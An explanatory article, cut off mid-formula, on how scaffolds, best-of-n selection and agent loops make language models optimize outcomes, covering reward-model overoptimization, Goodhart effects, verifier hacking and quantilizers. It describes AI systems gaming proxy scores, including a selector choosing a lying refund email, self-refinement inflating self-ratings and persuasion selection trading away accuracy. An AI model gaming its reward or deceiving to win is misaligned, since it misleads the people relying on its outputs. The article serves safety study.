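# How agent loops, best-of-n selection and tree search turn predictive AI models into outcome optimizers

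## How a predictor becomes part of a search for outcomes

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great many documents to predict the next word from the words before it. A model with only this training is a *predictor*. It imitates its data, and its training doesn't reward it for bringing about results in the world.

People rarely use such a model on its own. They put it inside ordinary software, usually called a *scaffold* or *harness*, that feeds it prompts, gives it memory and tools, runs what it writes and determines what happens next. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes scaffolding as code around a language model that adds to its abilities without changing its internals. A scaffold may just paste a question into a template. It may also draw a hundred outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or run the model in a loop until a test passes.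 With either of these last two methods, the whole system begins to behave like something that pursues a result, although the model inside it is unchanged.

AI safety researchers care about this because a search for a high score can find outcomes that the person who wrote the score never wanted. Some of them also hope to build safe systems by separating the part that predicts from the part that pursues goals, and a scaffold connects those two parts.

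### What happens when a model samples text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

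p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An output drawn this way is a *sample*. The procedure doesn't compare it with other outputs or evaluate what would happen if someone used it. For example, a request for a complaint letter produces the kind of letter that tends to follow such a request.

Software can also take the most likely token at every step instead of drawing at random. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) class this as a form of maximization in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to get outputs from language models. This method roughly maximizes the probability of the text, and the most probable letter isn't necessarily the one most likely to work.

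*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives the clearest account of a language model as a pure predictor, though it presents this as one of several hypotheses about how the model works internally. On this account, a prompt sets the condition that a certain text exists, and the model continues it as such a text would probably continue. Each output is the model's best prediction, and the model does not change an early output to make later ones easier to predict. An important exception is that the model may be predicting an agent. If the prompt introduces a ruthless lawyer, the continuation will read like the work of someone with an aim, because letters by ruthless lawyers do.

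### Proposer, scorer, selector, executor

A wrapped system has up to four parts. The *proposer* produces options, and is usually the language model. The *scorer* gives each option a number. The *selector* uses those numbers to decide which options to keep, often with a single line of code that takes the maximum. The *executor* carries out the options that were kept, by sending the email, running the program or displaying the answer.

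One model can both generate candidates and choose among them. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a short program that has a model write ten proofs of a theorem, five by contradiction and five by induction, and then prompts the same model to pick the best. The program uses the model as a black box, so anyone with ordinary paid access to a model can write a program like this.

A person can be the executor too. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, a user asks a text predictor for a better way to get a lot of paperclips. The predictor replies with a short script that calls the model for ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the script but doesn't run it. Running it would have supplied everything the predictor lacked. The structure is realistic enough, though the story proves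 nothing about real models. People have long disagreed about whether systems that leave the acting to people (*tool AI*) will stay that way.

The simplest selection method, *best-of-n*, is to draw n outputs from the model, score them and return the highest-scoring one. The scorer is commonly either a *reward model*, which has learned from human comparisons to score how good an output is, or a *verifier*, a program or model that judges whether an output is correct or how well it performs. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes work on repeated sampling that used automatic verifiers, such as unit tests and proof checkers, where the task had them, and otherwise used majority votes or reward models.

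None of these scores exactly measures what the user wants. Welleck and colleagues describe three levels. The first is what the user would find acceptable, which usually nobody can measure. The second is a reward function that stands in for acceptability, and the third is the scoring function that the software computes, which stands in for the reward. People usually shorten this to two terms, the *true reward*, which is the quality somebody cares about, and the *proxy reward*, which is the score used for selection.

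The gap between the metric and what people want matters more the harder a system selects. The best of two drafts is a text the model would often write anyway, but the best of ten thousand may be one it hardly ever writes. *KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far the distribution of selected outputs is from the model's ordinary distribution. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as selection favours outputs that the model alone would rarely produce. AISafety.info warns that a scaffold with more computation can do worse because it optimizes harder for a metric that differs from what people want.

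### Ten drafts of a refund email

Suppose a customer paid 80 euros for a kettle that broke after two months, and the shop has not offered a refund. A language model writes ten drafts of an email asking for the money back. Throughout this example, the model and prompt stay the same and only the software around them changes.

In the simplest version, a script sends the model's first draft. The model is the proposer and the script is the executor, but no step compares one draft with another. The email may well succeed anyway, since the model has learned from emails by people who wanted their money back.

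A reward model trained on people's comparisons of emails can then score the ten drafts, and the script can send the one with the highest score. This is best-of-10 selection. The winner is probably courteous, well organised and better by the raters' standards than a typical draft. However, the score does not measure how the shop would respond. A curt draft that names the relevant consumer law loses, even though it might have had a better chance of persuading the shop.

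The scaffold can instead ask the model how likely the shop is to pay within two weeks of receiving each draft, then send the draft with the highest forecast. Each of the ten answers is still just a prediction, but the line of code that takes the maximum uses them to choose a draft by its predicted consequences. The curt draft may now win, or one that falsely claims the kettle burned a child. A more accurate forecaster would not prevent this, because the lie may really raise the chance of a refund.

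Finally, the script can send a draft, wait for the reply, give the reply to the model for a revised email and send that. It checks the customer's bank account each morning and stops when 80 euros arrive. This is an *agent loop*, a cycle in which a model proposes an action, software executes it and the result goes back to the model. The script doesn't need to forecast the shop's response, because the shop's actual behaviour provides the score. The loop drops tactics that fail, and it continues if the shop offers only an apology or a voucher. It would also stop if an aunt happened to send the customer 80 euros. That is a harmless example of a *loophole*, a way to score well without doing what the scorer's author intended.

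Only the forecast and the loop select drafts by their consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for this. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. If the kettle shop got a new manager who only paid people who wrote fewer than fifty words, the single draft and the reward model's favourite would stay the same. The forecast would pick a different draft as soon as somebody put the new rule in the prompt. The loop would adapt without that information, after some failures.

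### What a score can depend on

A score can depend on the text, on a checked result, or on a change in the world.

A score on the text measures how an output reads, as the reward model does in the kettle example. Using the score in a loop doesn't change what it measures. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays using ratings from the same underlying model, acting as evaluator. The ratings rose, while human readers judged that the quality stayed the same or fell. Like the refund loop, that system acted, got feedback and tried again, but all its feedback was about the text of the essays.

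A checked result is a fact that the software establishes by running something, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. For the kettle, a small script could compare the order number, date and sum in each draft with the receipt. Good writing does not help a draft pass such a check, and the check can run without changing anything outside the computer. The check covers only what its author thought to include.

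A score for a change in the world can come from an observation, such as the bank balance, or from a forecast. If it comes from a forecast, the outcome depends heavily on exactly what the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy humans, as seen by cameras. It may end up with people who only look happy on camera. A refund scaffold that forecasts "the shop sends a confirmation" has the same weakness on a small scale, since the shop could send a confirmation without paying the refund.

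A fair objection to the distinction between text and world is that approval is also an effect on a person, so a reward model that predicts which draft raters will like is already predicting a consequence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, arguing that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. The distinction still holds, but only if we specify whose reaction counts. A customer emailing a shop needs a prediction of the shop's reaction, but a reward model for emails predicts the rater's.

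Two experiments show what changes when a scorer rates outcomes instead of taste. Both called their scorer a reward model, so that name doesn't show which of the two a scorer rates. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of subject lines for notification emails at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The company had always used the first words of the featured post. Subject lines from ChatGPT led to 6.5 percent fewer user sessions than that rule, and 2.8 percent fewer when the prompt told ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post. The team then trained a small model on about 50,000 examples from live tests, labelled by which subject line drew more clicks, and used it to choose between the old line and ChatGPT's. With the same text generator, sessions rose to 1 percent above the old rule, even though the small model was right only about 67 percent of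 the time. These are the company's own figures from its live tests. Choosing from more candidates did not clearly help. The small model's scores kept rising as the pool grew to five candidates, but a live test of larger pools showed no promising gain, which the team attributed to possible noise in that experiment.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's political opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, this predictor picked the reply it rated most persuasive from 12 candidates, or from 20 in a later study. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The predictor's score did not take accuracy into account. The researchers found some evidence that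 the errors were a by-product, since instructing a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. They also tried imitation, by training the same base models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues. Persuasion hardly changed (0.26 points, not statistically significant) and accuracy rose. With frontier models, selecting replies with the predictor added far less persuasion, about 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies vary less.

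A frozen chooser like this does not adapt when its readers change, so by the strict test of Kenton and colleagues it is not an agent, and neither is a thermostat. They would count the thermostat and the process that built it, taken together, as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Nextdoor's team checks the chooser's accuracy every day and retrains it after a drop of more than 10 percent, so the company and the chooser together do adapt.

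### When the score is already in the model

A bare predictor can also affect the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that its answers inform users' decisions, and that a forecast can change the probability of the event it forecasts. But a bare predictor has no step that selects answers for those effects. The same research programme, Scientist AI, tries to keep it that way. Bengio and colleagues write that its Predictor gives "predictions about the world, not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome", and training never rewards it for the effects its answers have once people use them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an external scaffold that receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. If the estimated risk of harm is too high, the system withholds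 its output. The formal safety argument covers the Predictor but not the goal given to the scaffold, and Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor could still be used inside an agentic system.

Most leading models of 2026 first learn to predict text and then go through *reinforcement learning* on tasks, in which the developer has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some of the scoring and selection therefore happens before any scaffold is added, and even a single sample from such a model reflects it. A pure predictor inside a wrapper is now mainly an early or experimental case, but it is easier to learn from, because an experimenter can change the scorer without changing the model and observe the effect.

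## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model: the OpenAI experiments of 2022

Best-of-n is the easiest selection method to study, because a single number, n, sets how hard it selects. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used reward models of many sizes to choose among up to 60,000 answers from one language model. As n grew, the reward models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the answers' true quality rose, peaked and then fell. This fall is called *overoptimization*.

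The three OpenAI researchers presented the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People at the company had already seen signs of it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes choosing the best of up to 2,048 summaries by different scores. One score was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Choosing by ROUGE gave clearly worse results than choosing by a reward model, and the results began to deteriorate at a much smaller n.

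Best-of-n worked well at moderate n, but nobody had a way to tell in advance how large n could safely become. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Taking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Human raters found even the best of 4 a significant improvement.

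### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the rise and fall with human raters is expensive. The differences are small, so raters must compare many pairs of answers for each value of n. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The researchers called it the *gold* reward model and treated its score as the true reward.

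The proposer, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. It had learned to imitate people's written answers to instructions, so it was still a predictor. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The researchers recorded only which answer had scored higher. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10,000 for testing, and used the other 90,000 to train the proxies, a set of smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model thus took the place of the people whose judgements an ordinary reward model learns from.

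For each value of n, the policy then generated n answers to a prompt, a proxy selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. The researchers shifted the scores so that the policy's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit equalled one standard deviation.

The experiments reused one batch of N answers per prompt for every n up to N. The proxy ranked the answers from worst to best. The answer in place i wins a random group of n if it is in the group and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold score of the winner for each n.

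### How far best-of-n moves the output

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by KL divergence. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, which follows from looking at ranks.

Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For one ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n samples has a u below some level t only if all n samples do, and the probability of that is tⁿ. Its density is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

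KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du

The integral on the right equals −1/n, which leaves

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

All logarithms here are natural. A rule that returned only answers from the top 1/n would have a KL of log n. Best-of-n has a slightly lower KL because its winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
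| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The distance grows slowly with n, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about 4 nats. The density n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before. The formula for the distance doesn't depend on the reward model, so a good reward model and a useless one move the output equally far, though to different answers.

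This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Papers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of n samples is the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is too high here because its derivation assumed that no two samples tie, and nearly all samples from this model do.

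The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. For n = 60,000, the likeliest answer must be much rarer than one in 3.6 billion. Questions that call for several paragraphs should easily meet this condition, but questions with two-word answers will not. The formula therefore probably overstates some of the largest distances in the OpenAI experiments. The measured rise and fall still holds, because the researchers computed KL from n, and a curve plotted against n would peak at the same number of samples.

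### The rise-and-fall law

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy. Multiplied out, the law is α√KL − β·KL. The loss grows in proportion to the KL distance and the gain only in proportion to its square root, so the loss must eventually overtake the gain.

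The gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the law gives a score of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score is back at zero, so selection has produced no improvement.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400. The best of 100 scores 1.18 and the best of 60,000 scores 1.16, so 600 times as much computation produces a slightly worse answer. Doubling β to 0.4 halves the peak score and moves the peak to about n = 12, reducing the best number of samples by a factor of more than a hundred. The gain is then gone by n = 1,400, and the best of 60,000 scores −0.84, far worse than a single ordinary sample.

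Finding this peak requires some access to the true reward, because the expected maximum of n proxy scores never falls as n grows. In the experiments, it kept rising well past the n at which the gold score began to fall.

The researchers chose the form of the law by trying several formulas on their data, so a good fit to that data might only show that the curve was flexible. They then tested the best-of-n formula on results they had not seen when they chose it. The earlier results went up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the curves fitted to the earlier results predicted the new gold scores well. The extrapolation was shorter than the sample counts suggest, because d, the variable in the law, rose only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16.

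The proxy scores were harder to fit. They looked almost linear in d, but a straight line fitted them badly, and the paper's fits underestimated them at larger distances. The paper therefore has a usable law for how the true reward changes, but not for how far the proxy score exceeds it.

### Bigger scorers, more data, bigger policies

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. The pattern did not hold for two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters, which were hardly better than chance at picking the preferred answer, and the researchers left them out.

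More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. α and β varied too irregularly with the amount of data to fit a formula, though Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

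The researchers suspected that a proxy's size and amount of training data matter only through their effect on its error on comparisons it has not seen. Two proxies with the same error should then hold up equally well under selection, even if one is large and trained on little data and the other is small and trained on a lot. The results weakly supported this. It would be useful if true, because a developer can measure that error with little computation before selecting anything.

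The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same proxy. The larger policy wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that the proxy's flaws determine how much selection is safe, and that the policy's size has little effect on that amount. However, two policies are too few to establish a trend, and both were small by the standards of later models.

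### The same scorer used for reinforcement learning

A developer can also use a reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues did this with the same proxies and again saw the gold score rise and fall, with a slightly different law:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Because log d grows more slowly than d, the decline starts later and is more gradual. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers doubted that it holds for very small distances, but the alternatives they tried made worse predictions at larger distances.

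Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to reach the point of decline. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL may be unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy could drift towards a different but equally good phrasing, which would increase the KL without changing either score. So 10 nats of KL in best-of-n and 10 nats in reinforcement learning do not represent the same amount of optimization.

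The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar comparison, in which human labellers found summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, although the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from its starting point.

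OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same point, so it is suitable only for small amounts of optimization. A developer who wants stronger optimization for the same score can train the model instead.

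### Why the true score falls

Noise is the obvious explanation when the highest-scoring answer is worse than its proxy score suggests. If the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be good, but its error is also likely to be favourable. Manheim and Garrabrant called this effect *regressional* in their 2018 classification of four types of Goodhart effect.

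If gold scores and errors are both normally distributed with mean zero, then for an answer with proxy score p

expected gold score = p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, an answer that scores 3 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 1.5. Harder selection still raises the expected gold score, but only half as much as it raises the proxy score. With other variances the fraction changes but stays positive, so a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues prove this relation for normal errors and, as a close approximation, for errors confined to a very narrow range. Noise of this sort could flatten the gold score curve in the OpenAI experiments but could not make it fall. The measured gold score did fall, so something else must have been involved.

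Errors with occasional extreme values behave differently. Suppose a bug gives one draft in a thousand an enormous random bonus, unrelated to the draft's quality. The best of 10 drafts will nearly always be free of it. A pool of 10,000 drafts will contain about ten bonuses, and the draft with the largest bonus will win whatever its quality. As n grows, the winner's average quality rises at first and then sinks back to that of an ordinary draft. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a similar general result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than the original model. With light tails this does not happen. A falling curve therefore rules out light-tailed noise, but not every kind of random error.

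*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies tasks where answers are either right or wrong. It shows that best-of-n can keep improving as n grows, even when rewards are heavy-tailed, if most of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different effect, *extremal* Goodhart. A proxy learns which features go with quality in its training data, and selection then picks answers unlike that data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so when answers are so long that the extra text no longer helps. OpenAI had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

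The numbers make this plausible. The answer that the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is, by that score, roughly a one-in-60,000 answer. The proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, which contained at most 180,000 answers spread over many prompts, so it could have learned from only a handful that were comparably extreme.

The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d. On this reading, the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope reflects noise, and β reflects extremal failure. The decline of β in larger proxies would then mean that they generalize better to unusual answers. This is an interpretation, since no experiment varied one effect while holding the other fixed. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers agreed that only part of the regressional effect separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

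Manheim and Garrabrant's other two types are *causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart. In the causal type, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but choosing long answers doesn't make them informative. In these experiments, this effect would look much like noise. In the adversarial type, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could. All their results come from GPT-3 models that were not deceptive, so the peak they measured can't be used to judge how much selection is safe with a deceptive model.

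### Verifier hacking in image generators

The same problem appears outside language. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the rest of the procedure is fixed, the starting noise determines the picture, so a program can apply best-of-n by trying many starting noises and keeping the highest-scoring picture. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this method with several learned scorers, which they call verifiers, and named the resulting failure *verifier hacking*.

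In the first experiments, the image generator started from up to 256 different noises for each picture, and an image classifier chose the result that it most confidently assigned to the requested category. The Inception Score, a standard measure that rewards recognizable images, kept improving as the search grew. FID, another standard measure, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real photographs, got worse past a certain point. Further measurements showed that this happened because the set was losing variety, even though the individual pictures were becoming more realistic. The classifier scores one picture at a time, so it can give high scores to many nearly identical pictures.

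This result therefore only partly resembles the language experiments. There, the gold score fell because the individual answers chosen were worse. Here, each picture was fine, but the collection as a whole got worse in a way that no score for a single picture can measure.

A second set of experiments is closer to the OpenAI result. Ma and colleagues generated pictures from written descriptions and selected them either for beauty, using a model that predicts aesthetic ratings, or for fit to the description, using a measure called CLIPScore. Selecting for beauty raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 but slightly lowered CLIPScore, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 but slightly lowered the aesthetic score, to 5.68. A separate language model graded the pictures out of 100 on five criteria, and its overall marks rose from about 84 to 86 with either kind of selection.

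Selecting for beauty did more harm when the task depended on qualities the scorer did not measure. On a benchmark that checks whether pictures match details of the description, it lowered five of the six scores. Four of these drops were small, but the score for correct textures fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

### What the gold score leaves out

The gold model made the OpenAI measurements affordable, but it is also their main weakness. One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Without selection, the answer was a ramble about mussels. The proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers up to 1,000, the top-scoring answer was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. These results fit the law, but the top-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the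 correct answer's score.

The researchers point out that single questions don't follow the smooth averaged curve, so a late recovery is not surprising in itself. But the gold model was wrong to rank "pothole" above "sponge", and the experiment could not detect the error because it treated the gold model's score as the truth. In this case, the proxy selected a wrong answer that the gold model scored highly.

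Every learned reward also has a gap between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers can choose an answer that only appears to serve their purpose. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They call this gap the chief limitation of their work, because the experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from its labels.

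The proxies may also have been unusually good stand-ins for the gold model. Both were GPT-3 models with a score output attached, and reward models of one family could make the same errors. If they do, the gold score would miss some of the damage that people would notice. The comparisons were also more consistent than real labels, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. The researchers saw visually similar curves with WebGPT but called for tests in other settings. The values of α and β are specific to their models and data, so a developer could reuse the form of the law but would have to measure a new peak.

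Finally, every score in the language experiments concerned the text of an answer, like the reward model's score for the refund emails. The KL formula would be the same for a score that forecasts whether the shop will pay, because the formula depends only on ranks. These experiments could not test whether the true result would rise and fall in the same way.

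## Methods that limit how hard best-of-n selects

Researchers in the 2022 experiments found the peak of the true reward by measuring it at many values of n, which is usually impractical for a developer. But with any scorer, even a badly flawed one, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so it returns a bad output of ordinary probability ε with probability at most nε.

The selector can only return a text that the model has drawn. If a text has probability ε of appearing in each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε. (Beirami and colleagues use the same probability in one of their bounds on KL divergence.) The same reasoning applies to a whole class of outputs. Suppose one refund email in 1,000 falsely claims that the kettle burned a child. Even if the reward model scores these emails highest, the best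 of 10 will contain the lie at most 1 percent of the time. For the best of 1,000, the nε bound reaches 100 percent and offers no protection, and by the exact formula the selected email can contain the lie up to 63 percent of the time.

The bound extends to harms of different sizes. If each output's harm is scored at zero or more, the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of one ordinary sample. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful, but does need a model whose ordinary outputs have an expected harm low enough that n times it is still acceptable.

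All this applies to a single selection. A system that takes the best of 10 options at each of six successive steps can make a particular sequence of choices up to a million times as likely as the model alone would, a larger factor than the 60,000 in the OpenAI experiments.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule with the same kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to systems that maximize a utility function. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It sorts them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth if q is 0.1.

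A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions measures that tenth by probability under the base distribution, not by number of actions. In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on LessWrong, one reader asked whether a superintelligent system could generate thousands of trivial variations of a dangerous action to crowd out the others. Another answered that the actions are sampled from the base distribution, so the system doesn't choose which ones are on the list.

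A q-quantilizer makes each action well inside its top fraction 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and it gives actions below that fraction a probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is 100. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same guarantee as best-of-n.

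With q = 0.1, the quantilizer always selects from the top tenth of actions, and the average rank of its selections is the 95th percentile. The best of 10 samples falls outside the top tenth about 35 percent of the time, and its average rank is only the 91st percentile. Under the same cap on probability ratios, the quantilizer scores higher because it raises the probability of the best actions as far as the cap allows and never selects the others. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that no other rule with the same cap achieves a higher expected utility.

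The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is larger, though, at 2.30 nats compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. For rare disasters, the largest probability ratio matters more than this average. The rules are similar enough in practice that a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as simpler and "almost as good".

MIRI also discusses an old objection to systems that aim only for a good enough result, which is that such a system might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to get the result. A quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution rarely includes building a maximizer, so the protection depends heavily on that distribution. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. For example, if a system quantilizes each day of trading separately, correlated choices can together do much more harm than the limit for a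 single day.

Carey worked out when the guarantee is useful. He split the true reward into an explicit part U, which the system can compute, and an implicit part I, which it can't. The system also has demonstrations by people, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. If I is never positive, so that the explicit reward can only overestimate the true one, a quantilizer satisfies

expected true reward ≥ expected U − k/q

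A smaller q raises the expected explicit reward but also raises the possible loss. With k = 0.1, the possible loss is 1 at q = 0.1 and 10 at q = 0.01.

The guarantee fails if the implicit reward has no upper limit. A few excellent demonstrations could then offset some terrible ones in the average, and the quantilizer might select the terrible ones. If the reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

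Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In a driving task with two hills, the explicit reward was how far right the car was, and a system trained to maximize it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In a task with a hopping robot, the explicit reward was for leaning forward, and the optimizer learned to fall over. The third task was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

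The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a 0.01-quantilizer was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is more favourable than these results. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because the systems learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, but the results show that a good guarantee can come with mediocre performance.

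### Stopping near the peak

A developer can't use a limit on harm to find the n that gives the best answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to find that n and stop there, which they call *hedging*. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

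Let u again be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average true reward of answers at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

R(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the winner's rank approaches 1, so R(n) approaches the true reward at the top of the proxy's ranking. R(n) must eventually fall if the answers there are worse than those a moderate n selects, but it doesn't fall if answers keep improving all the way to the top.

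Khalaf and colleagues go further, with a theorem that R(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The true reward could then only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it is false for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and for the top one in a million, and is 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.09 for one sample, 0.70 for 20, 0.001 for 1,000 and almost 1 for ten million, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if g changes direction only once, which is plausible for an average over many prompts but less safe to assume for a single prompt.

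At a peak, the slope of R(n) is zero, which gives the condition

∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

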